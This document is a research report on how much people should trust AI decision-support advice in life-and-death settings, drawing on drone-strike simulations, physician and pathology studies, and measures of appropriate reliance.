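# Trust and Doubt in AI Advice for Life-and-Death Decisions

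## What does it mean to trust AI advice the right amount?

A decision support system is software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the choice to a person. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients who may be getting worse and to mark suspicious areas on scans, and armed forces use them to help pick targets. The person who decides is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but experiments with simulated drone strikes have shown that people often fail to. Some researchers have concluded that anyone facing a life-and-death choice should practice deliberate skepticism, which means adopting a policy in advance of doubting AI advice when the decision is grave. That could mean discounting all such advice by the same amount, checking it by a fixed habit, or scrutinizing it harder as the risk rises. Judging any of these policies requires an account of how much trust is right.

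A case from an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, illustrates the problem. The hospital's computer system flagged a newly arrived elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her blood pressure was dangerously low, and early treatment matters a great deal in sepsis. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take her vital signs and begin intravenous fluids. Hart then saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and a large, fast dose of fluid could be dangerous. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that when Hart objected, the supervising nurse told him to follow the standard protocol. The patient got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician stepped in.

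### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Most researchers define trust as a person's attitude that the AI will help them reach their goal in a situation of risk and uncertainty. Reliance is whether the person follows the AI's advice. People usually rely more on AI they trust, but they can also follow advice they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank advisor but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Pressure from a superior can have the same effect. Hart doubted the recommendation, but his supervisor told him to carry it out anyway. If he had obeyed, an observer would have recorded reliance even though he had very little trust in the advice.

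Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. These labels describe outcomes rather than motives, so a doctor who weighs everything carefully but accepts a wrong recommendation has still over-relied.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one common cause of over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes people deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available to them. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as Hart would have done by giving the full dose with the catheter in plain view. In an error of omission, a person misses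 something because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse sees no sepsis alert, assumes the patient is fine and doesn't check further. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate than the alternative.

### Matching trust to capability

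Most of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controls. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, usually because of false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most warnings are false and operators start to ignore them. Abuse is automating a task, as a designer or manager, without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the machine.

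Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), examined how trust contributes to the misuse and disuse of automation. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Because trust can be too high or too low, Lee and See argued that it should match what the automation can do. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

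Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match a system's capability. Calibration is how well trust matches capability overall. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; when it is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust tracks a particular function of the system, or its performance at a particular moment. A nurse who knows how often the sepsis alert is right has well-calibrated trust in the alert as a whole. To catch the problem that Hart caught, that nurse also needs to trust the alert-and-fluids routine less when the patient is on dialysis.

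Lee and See placed trust on a single scale and used "distrust" for trust that falls short of the system's capability. A newer view treats trust and distrust as two dimensions. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) takes this view from organizational research, where Lewicki and colleagues had argued that a person can have a good deal of both toward the same partner. Low trust means not expecting the AI to help, while high distrust means being actively wary, skeptical and vigilant. When both are high, people use the AI's help and keep watching for the risks. A nurse in that state would hurry to the bedside after a sepsis alert and would still look for reasons to hold back the fluid.

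Some evidence supports the split between trust and distrust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI, which yields a single trust score. Two separate factors, one for the seven trust items and one for the five distrust items, fitted people's answers much better than one. The paper rightly does not treat the theoretical question as settled, since wording alone can also split answers between positively and negatively worded items. The better fit also doesn't show that people who score high on both trust and distrust make better decisions. Even so, a single averaged score can put a vigilant user and an indifferent one at the same point in the middle of the scale. Peters and Scharlau cite a review in which only 14% of studies on appropriate trust considered distrust at all.

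### Measuring appropriate reliance

Attitudes aside, one can count what people do. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the method that about half of recent experiments on appropriate reliance now use. Each participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The researchers set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who already held the AI's answer has not shown whether they would have followed it. Two shares remain:

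- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right resists the AI's wrong advice.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI separately read the same 100 scans and answer yes or no to whether each one shows a tumor. Both are right on 56 scans, only the radiologist is right on 14, only the AI is right on 24, and neither is right on 6. So the radiologist alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. They disagree on 38 scans, and whether the AI's advice helps or hurts depends on whose answer the radiologist chooses for those.

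| How the radiologist treats the advice | Switches to right advice (of 24) | Resists wrong advice (of 14) | Final answers that match the AI | Correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0 | 14 | 62 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 24 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Trusting reader | 18 | 7 | 87 | 81 |
| Skeptical reader | 12 | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| Perfect discrimination | 24 | 14 | 86 | 94 |

The trusting reader has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 50%, and does slightly better than the AI alone. The skeptical reader resists more of the bad advice, 71% of it, but does worse overall. The extra doubt prevented errors on three scans where the trusting reader followed wrong advice, but caused errors on six that the AI had right. A uniform discount on AI advice has roughly this effect when the AI is right in most disagreements. With a weaker AI that was wrong in most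 of them, the same added doubt could improve accuracy. The count also treats every mistake as equally bad, although a missed tumor and a needless biopsy are not. How much evidence each kind of action needs is discussed later, under decision thresholds.

The larger gap is between 81 and 94, and changing the overall level of doubt does very little to close it. The trusting reader follows the AI in 25 of the 38 disagreements and the perfect reader follows it in 24, so they differ mainly in which advice they take.

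Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalized this observation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, is the gap between the best attainable score and the score of an ideal reader who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. Discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, is the gap between that ideal reader's score and the person's own. The trusting reader follows the AI 25 times. An ideal reader held to 25 would get 93 scans right, so one of the trusting reader's 13 lost scans comes from the level of reliance and 12 come from poor discrimination. The skeptical reader follows the AI only 16 times. An ideal reader held to 16 would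 get 86 right, so eight of the skeptical reader's 16 lost scans come from each cause. The wrong level of doubt does lose scans, but the trusting reader has very little to gain by adjusting it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, and Bansal and colleagues had suspected that this was why the AI's explanations did not help. But correcting only how often participants followed the AI would have improved their performance little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. The main estimate surely overstates the loss because it assumes a reasoner who can tell every good recommendation from every bad one, but a more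 conservative calculation supported the same conclusion.

The same caution applies to the 94 in the table. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognize, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. Perfect discrimination is an upper limit, and how close a real radiologist can get to it depends on whether the AI's mistakes come with any signs the radiologist can detect.

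"Over-reliance" has two definitions that are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues use it for a rate of reliance that is too high across many decisions, and by that definition the trusting reader over-relies by a single scan. Judged case by case, the same reader over-relies seven times and under-relies six times. Both descriptions are accurate, but the thirteen mistakes are visible only under the case-by-case definition, which this report uses from here on.

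### What agreement with the AI hides

Many studies count how often people agree with the AI and report the result as trust. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed, Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting agreement.

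The table shows that the number of matches with the AI is a poor measure of how well a reader uses its advice. A radiologist who never looks at the AI still matches it on 62 scans because both are competent. The trusting reader matches it on 87 scans and the perfect reader on 86, yet the perfect reader makes 13 more correct diagnoses. Some researchers instead use the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people move to the AI's answer. This excludes coincidental agreement but still counts good and bad switches alike.

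Trust as an attitude only moderately predicts behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Behavior can also change while trust stays nearly the same. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the share of wrong answers that people corrected on its advice rose from about 30% to 39%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

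Their results also show why one needs both shares. Without highlighting, people resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, but they also rejected right advice 70% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues read the first figure as a sign that participants could tell when the AI was wrong. But participants kept their own answer in about seven disagreements out of ten whether the advice was right or wrong, which looks much more like stubbornness than discernment. With highlighting, they followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, a real but modest gap.

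Even a score for appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, can mislead unless the two are reported separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. When the AI is right more often than wrong, that change can raise the overall score even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

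All of these measures work only if someone knows the right answer and the question stays fixed. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers apply calibration to many decisions where neither condition holds. For example, the woman in Henderson may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct and the danger came from the dose of fluid that the hospital's protocol attached to it. Hart's objection could then count as under-reliance if researchers score the alert, but it was appropriate if they score the treatment.

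## How readily do people follow wrong AI advice in grave decisions, and why?

In experiments, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and count how often people abandon a correct judgment because a machine's advice contradicts it. In simulated decisions about whether to kill, people usually changed their answers when the machine's advice differed from theirs, even though the advice was random. Wrong AI advice has also misled doctors, though the size of the effect varies widely with the task and with how researchers measure it.

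### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people control of a simulated armed drone that flew to 12 sites, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a check mark for enemies and four had a tilde for civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its mark, and had to remember which mark it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered and rated their confidence again, and the robot commented once more. Participants then either fired a missile or withdrew.

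The robot agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the answer was correct. It did not process the images. Participants didn't know this, but the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct. To make the stakes vivid, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. The researchers also said enemies left alive would kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

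| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Went against their first identification in the strike decision when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

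The online group did worse than a coin toss in these disagreements. Because the robot's advice was random, it was as likely to disagree with a right answer as with a wrong one, and most first answers were right. So although the robot was right half the time overall, it was right in only about 28% of disagreements in the laboratory and 35% online. Someone who ignored the robot would have done much better.

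UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% but doesn't mention that this applies only to trials where the robot disagreed with the person. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer, so the drop across all 12 trials was roughly half as large.

Participants did show some discernment, as they were more likely to keep a correct first answer than a wrong one. They were also less willing to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to strike than to persuade them not to. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people making real decisions might likewise be less likely to follow bad advice to do harm than bad advice to refrain from it.

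People became about 16 points more confident in both experiments when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement carried no information. Those who kept their answer after it objected lost about 9 points of confidence in the laboratory and 8 online. The robot's agreement could therefore make someone more confident in a wrong answer, which a count of reversals would not show.

Making the robot more humanlike had very little effect on people's decisions. In the laboratory, some participants sat with a life-size humanoid robot that gestured and made facial expressions, while others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Their decisions did not detectably differ. Online, people reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 68.9% with a talking machine that looked nothing like a person. When that machine gave its verdicts only in a text box,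 people still reversed 65.1% of the time. Removing the face and voice from a targeting system would probably do little to prevent such deference.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their study. The task did not resemble real military target identification and was not especially stressful. They did not recruit soldiers, police officers or emergency medics, and they call for studies that do. They also adjusted the memory test so that people would feel unsure. The results show how people behave when their own evidence is poor and they can't find out how well the AI is doing. Whether switching was unreasonable, given what participants believed about the robot, depends on how much evidence such a decision requires, which a later section discusses.

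### Physicians and a false classification

Professionals who can see the results of their decisions might do better. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited online. The first had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of experience, and the second had 118 with an average of 11. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease, one at a time. The physicians read that an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. They chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

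The classification was false because the label made no difference to a patient's chances of recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Drug that worked (correct rating 50) | Drug that did nothing (correct rating 0) |
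|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Slightly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "slightly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

With the working drug, the average physician withheld treatment from about 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavorable label, compared with 3 of the 30 with the favorable one. Each of those ten extra untreated patients had a 20% chance of recovery instead of 70%, which comes to about five lost recoveries per physician. Physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the one that worked.

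The AI's label explains the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but not why physicians rated a useless drug at 47 even for patients who supposedly responded poorly to it. Vinas and colleagues attribute this rating to a causal illusion, in which people tend to credit a treatment when both the treatment and recovery are common. They had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, in which members of the public saw false labels that weren't described as coming from an AI. None of the physicians saw labels from a human colleague or a printed guideline, so the experiments can't show whether a label from an AI is more persuasive than the same label from another source.

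Vinas and colleagues also take seriously a more charitable explanation. Most physicians learn to work within tested classifications and to challenge them only for a strong reason. Here they faced an unfamiliar disease with no patient history, and they may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI. That could well justify their early treatment choices, but it is a weaker defense of their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes that contradicted the classification.

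### When AI helps on average

Outright bad advice is a harsh test, because most AIs in clinical use are right fairly often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic testing, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later they assessed the same images with estimates from a functioning AI on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

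The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used to decide on one kind of DNA sequencing. But there, the AI led to slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 assessments, the AI's correct estimate led an expert who had been wrong to switch to the correct side.

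This 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, while the 58% and 67% from the drone experiments are shares of disagreements only. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that experts are nearly immune to wrong advice. However, some of the 38 harmful changes might have happened without any AI. Estimates of tumor cells vary a good deal, and no group repeated the task unaided after two weeks to show how much experts change their minds on their own. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields, so 7% is not unusual.

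### Distrust in words and in choices

People who say they distrust a machine may still shift their decisions toward its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets through three months of command exercises. Each cadet worked with an assistant that helped gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

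The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million. After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimize total deaths, and they chose again. The assistant then advised them to minimize civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

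Many cadets with a robot assistant questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (48.8%) changed their choice after its first recommendation, compared with 10 of the 21 with a human assistant (47.6%). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and about half ended with their original choice. By the end, the cadets as a whole leaned slightly more toward protecting civilians than they had at first.

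The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the shifts don't count as over-reliance. The study also doesn't show that the cadets who complained about the robot were the ones who followed it, and at least one who voiced distrust initially kept their answer. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human, and some cadets might have changed their answer just because they had a second chance to think. Still, the robot seems to have changed people's answers about as often as a human did, despite widespread doubts about its morals.

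Cadets rarely said they had deferred to the advice, and such statements never exceeded 8% of the explanations. Most gave reasons of their own, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to accept risk, but the balance of those reasons shifted with the advice. People who adopt a recommendation this way may sincerely believe they reached the conclusion independently. This is a problem for any policy of deliberate skepticism that relies on people noticing when they defer.

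### Why people give way

The clearest influence in the drone experiments was people's uncertainty about their own judgment. Those who reversed their identification had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100 in the laboratory and 50 online, while those who kept theirs had started at 66 and 67. After people reversed, their confidence stayed flat in the laboratory and rose by only 4 points online. Similarly, the pathology experts relied less on the AI when they had more years of experience or had felt surer of their unaided estimates.

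People reasonably seek help when unsure, but their uncertainty is not evidence that the AI knows better, because a blurred image or an unusual patient can be too difficult for both the person and the AI. Experience can help or hurt, since Rosbach and colleagues point out that the experts who rely less on the AI may also reject its good advice.

People also tend to assume that the AI is competent. Online participants in the drone study rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had seen no evidence of its performance. The more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more often they switched. Holbrook's explanation, in UC Merced's announcement, is that people see AI do something extraordinary in one domain and assume it will do equally well in another.

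That is plausible, but the experiments did not test where the belief came from. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had already followed it. The physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, so belief in the AI's competence can't fully explain why people follow its advice.

Another influence is anchoring, the pull of a number or answer that a person has already seen. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final figures, while the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 20% tumor cells and the AI estimates 40%. With those weights, the expert's final figure would be about 29%, which is less than halfway to the AI's estimate but still above the 25% threshold. The pull was weaker when the AI's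 estimate was worse than the expert's own, but it did not disappear.

Combining two estimates is often wise because their errors partly cancel out, but it does harm when poor advice gets too much weight. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, see a machine's recommendation and then revise their estimate. The most common strategy was to average the two using fixed weights. Only a minority became more suspicious when the recommendation was far from their own estimate, and none did so consistently in both the opening and closing phases. With fixed weights, a recommendation twice as far away shifts a person's estimate twice as much, so a large error can do more damage than a small one.

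These participants did learn from results. After every trial, the screen showed the true proportions and the machine's error. When the researchers made the recommendations less accurate, the average weight people gave them fell from 0.57 to 0.32. But on the first inaccurate trial, before anyone had seen the result, the weight was still about 0.50, so people noticed that the advice had become bad mainly by seeing it fail. Participants in the drone experiments never got to see the advice fail, which probably explains some of their willingness to keep following a random adviser.

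The physicians did see outcomes and still failed to learn. Love and colleagues showed participants the machine's error directly, whatever the participant had done, whereas a physician saw only what happened to a patient under the treatment the physician chose. To discover that the labels were false, the physician had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug in both groups, and the labels influenced how many patients ended up in each comparison.

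At the average treatment rates for the useless drug, a physician would see roughly this:

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| "Slightly sensitive" | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

The recovery rate is about 70% throughout, but a physician who mostly remembers successful treatments will recall twice as many among the patients the AI called highly sensitive. Only seven patients in that group went untreated, so the physician sees little evidence that they would have recovered anyway. In this kind of selective testing, people act on the AI's advice and so collect too little of the evidence that would show it is wrong. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often to "slightly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them, with a correlation of 0.57. This correlation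 fits the explanation, although the design can't prove that the doses caused the ratings.

Time pressure made the pathology experts rely more on the AI. They assessed half of the images under a 10-second countdown, which raised their average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate completely. Harmful changes were equally frequent under both conditions, at 19 in 280 assessments, but they were more serious under the countdown. The average error in those cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. These averages come from few cases, and a countdown only roughly reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's backlog.

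Even people with time to check automated advice may not do so closely. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little to catch its failures. They concluded that both depend heavily on attention. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, a claim this report compares with newer trials in its discussion of training.

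Vicente and Matute (2023) found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* that people made more errors when an AI mislabelled evidence they could inspect themselves. Psychology students classified 60 simulated tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Half of the students saw an AI's label with each sample. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of cells and could be classified correctly by careful inspection. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. In a further experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, so switching off a faulty system may not be enough to restore independent judgment.

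The students with the AI still got nearly eight of the ten misleading samples right, far better than the drone participants did when the robot disagreed with them. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the students could look at the cells again, while the drone participants had only their memory of what they had briefly seen. Being able to check seems to help considerably, provided that people do it.

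### Why a more reliable AI can leave more errors uncaught

How closely people check also depends on the system's recent performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents that write code, participants were better at catching a hidden defect when it came immediately after a visible failure. The advantage shrank if the agent produced a correct result in between. Several participants said that an obvious error had made them examine later work more carefully.

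Research on older kinds of automation has found similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied a system's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job manually. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that users are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

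A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Whether the total number of missed errors rises depends on which change is larger. Suppose that radiologists read 1,000 scans with one of three AI systems. The figures are invented:

| AI accuracy | Errors by the AI | Share that radiologists catch | Errors that radiologists miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 30 |
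| 95% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Moving from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the AI's errors, but the share that the radiologists miss more than doubles, from 30% to 80%. They therefore miss 40 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 30. At 99% accuracy, the AI makes only 10 errors per 1,000 cases, so fewer would be missed even if nobody checked anything. Higher accuracy leads to more missed errors only when the share people miss grows by a larger factor than the AI's errors shrink. The evidence that people catch a smaller share of a reliable system's errors is much stronger than the evidence that they miss more errors in total.

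Some decline in checking is also reasonable. A radiologist who carefully rereads scans can expect to find one AI error in every ten with the 90% system, but only one in every hundred with the 99% system. *Looks Fine to Me* similarly argues that effective oversight of coding agents should not require constant vigilance and that delegating routine work can be appropriate.

People may check a system's advice no more carefully in cases where its good record doesn't apply. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that confidently predicts a low risk of cancer for a case unlike those in its training data. A busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. The article also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and a reassuring result gives the clinician little reason to look again.

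## What is the argument for doubting AI advice whenever lives are at stake?

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist who helped lead the drone-strike experiments, drew a practical lesson from them. UC Merced's announcement reports his call for "a consistent application of doubt" toward AI, especially in life-or-death decisions. It adds that the findings could apply to police officers deciding whether to use lethal force and to paramedics deciding whom to treat first. Holbrook did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks and the paper suggest one:

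1. People facing grave decisions tend to follow AI advice even when it is unreliable.
2. Following wrong advice in such decisions can kill someone.
3. At the moment of decision, people often can't tell how reliable the advice is.
4. A policy of doubting the advice would prevent more harm than it caused.
5. So people should adopt that policy whenever lives are at stake.

Holbrook and colleagues defend the first three steps. On the third, they point out that people often make grave decisions, as in emergency triage, without knowing how they will turn out. They don't defend the fourth step, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Doubt would have helped in their experiments because the robot's advice was random, so ignoring it would have done no harm. Most AI systems in real use do better than chance, and Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI may save lives where it outperforms people.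 Whether the fourth step is true depends on the system and on what people are supposed to do when they doubt its advice.

### Three policies called doubt

Suppose a paramedic arrives at a crash with several injured people, and an AI ranks them by how urgently they need treatment. Each reading of deliberate skepticism would have the paramedic do something different:

| Policy | What the paramedic does | What the paramedic needs to know |
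|---|---|---|
| Uniform discount | Treats every 90% estimate from the AI as if it were 75% | How far the AI's estimates, or people's trust in them, run too high |
| Fixed habit of checking | Checks everyone's pulse and breathing before following the ranking | How to do the check |
| Scrutiny scaled to risk | Accepts the AI's order for two people with broken wrists, but examines a man closely before leaving him because the AI ranked him as beyond help | Which mistakes would do the most harm |

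Unlike giving the advice less weight, checking it adds information about the patient, so it can help show which advice is wrong. That was the trusting reader's main difficulty in the earlier radiology example.

Holbrook and colleagues don't say which policy they have in mind. One remedy they suggest testing is making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, which is much closer to a fixed habit than to giving its advice less weight.

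### Doubt as a correction for deference

The simplest argument for uniformly discounting AI advice when lives are at stake is that people give it too much weight, so they should deliberately give it less. This treats their deference like the error of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy, which can be corrected by subtracting two kilograms.

People's deference to AI varies far more than the error of a faulty scale. Participants in the drone experiments usually deferred to the AI, while the people judging hotel reviews usually kept their own answers. A discount large enough to help the first group would make the second group's judgments worse. People would also find the discount hard to apply because, like the military cadets, they seldom report that they have deferred. The argument works only where someone has measured that a particular group follows a particular system too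 often.

Psychological research on distrust gives another reason for caution. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but had no general advantage. It also discusses the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls distrust a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more alert to false information but also pushes them to disbelieve correct information. Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but notes that this helps only people who know enough about the subject to evaluate the claim.

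### When a mistake cannot be undone

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. In an example quoted by Wavell, Rudner says people should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Later philosophers kept the principle. Douglas (2009), quoted in *Inductive Risk*, tells scientists to weigh the social and ethical consequences of error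 and "set burdens of proof accordingly."

Applied to AI advice, this is a good argument for applying more scrutiny when the risk is greater. A recommendation to fire a missile needs stronger support than a recommendation to reroute a supply truck. But it is a poor argument for trusting all high-stakes advice less by the same amount, because rejecting advice can also be a grave mistake. An article from the Prindle Institute (2021) gives the example of a doctor who may accept weaker evidence that a patient has cancer than that the patient doesn't, because missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. If an AI flags a possible tumor, the high stakes are a reason to order another test even if the doctor is inclined to doubt the flag. If the AI reports a clear scan, the same stakes are a reason to look again. A uniform reduction in trust would make the doctor discount the tumor warning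 as much as the clear result.

Doubting the advice could also undo a choice the system's developers made on purpose. A system that gives yes-or-no answers has a cutoff, and developers must trade missed cases against false alarms when they set it. If they set it to catch faint signs of disease, many of the system's flags will be false, and a doctor who discounts the flags for that reason removes the protection against missed cases.

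One remedy is to replace the verdict with a probability. *Medical AI, inductive risk and the communication of uncertainty* proposes this for brain-injured patients who don't respond outwardly to commands but may show responsive brain activity. AI systems that look for this activity produce many false positives, and telling families the overall error rate could confuse or alarm them. The proposed procedure grades the strength of the evidence and converts it into a probability for the individual patient. Doctors and families could then decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

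Irreversibility seems to make waiting the better response to doubt. A commander who holds fire can often fire later, but can't undo a strike. This is a strong reason to wait when waiting keeps both options open, but a much weaker one when delay can also kill, as in the scenario of the drone experiments.

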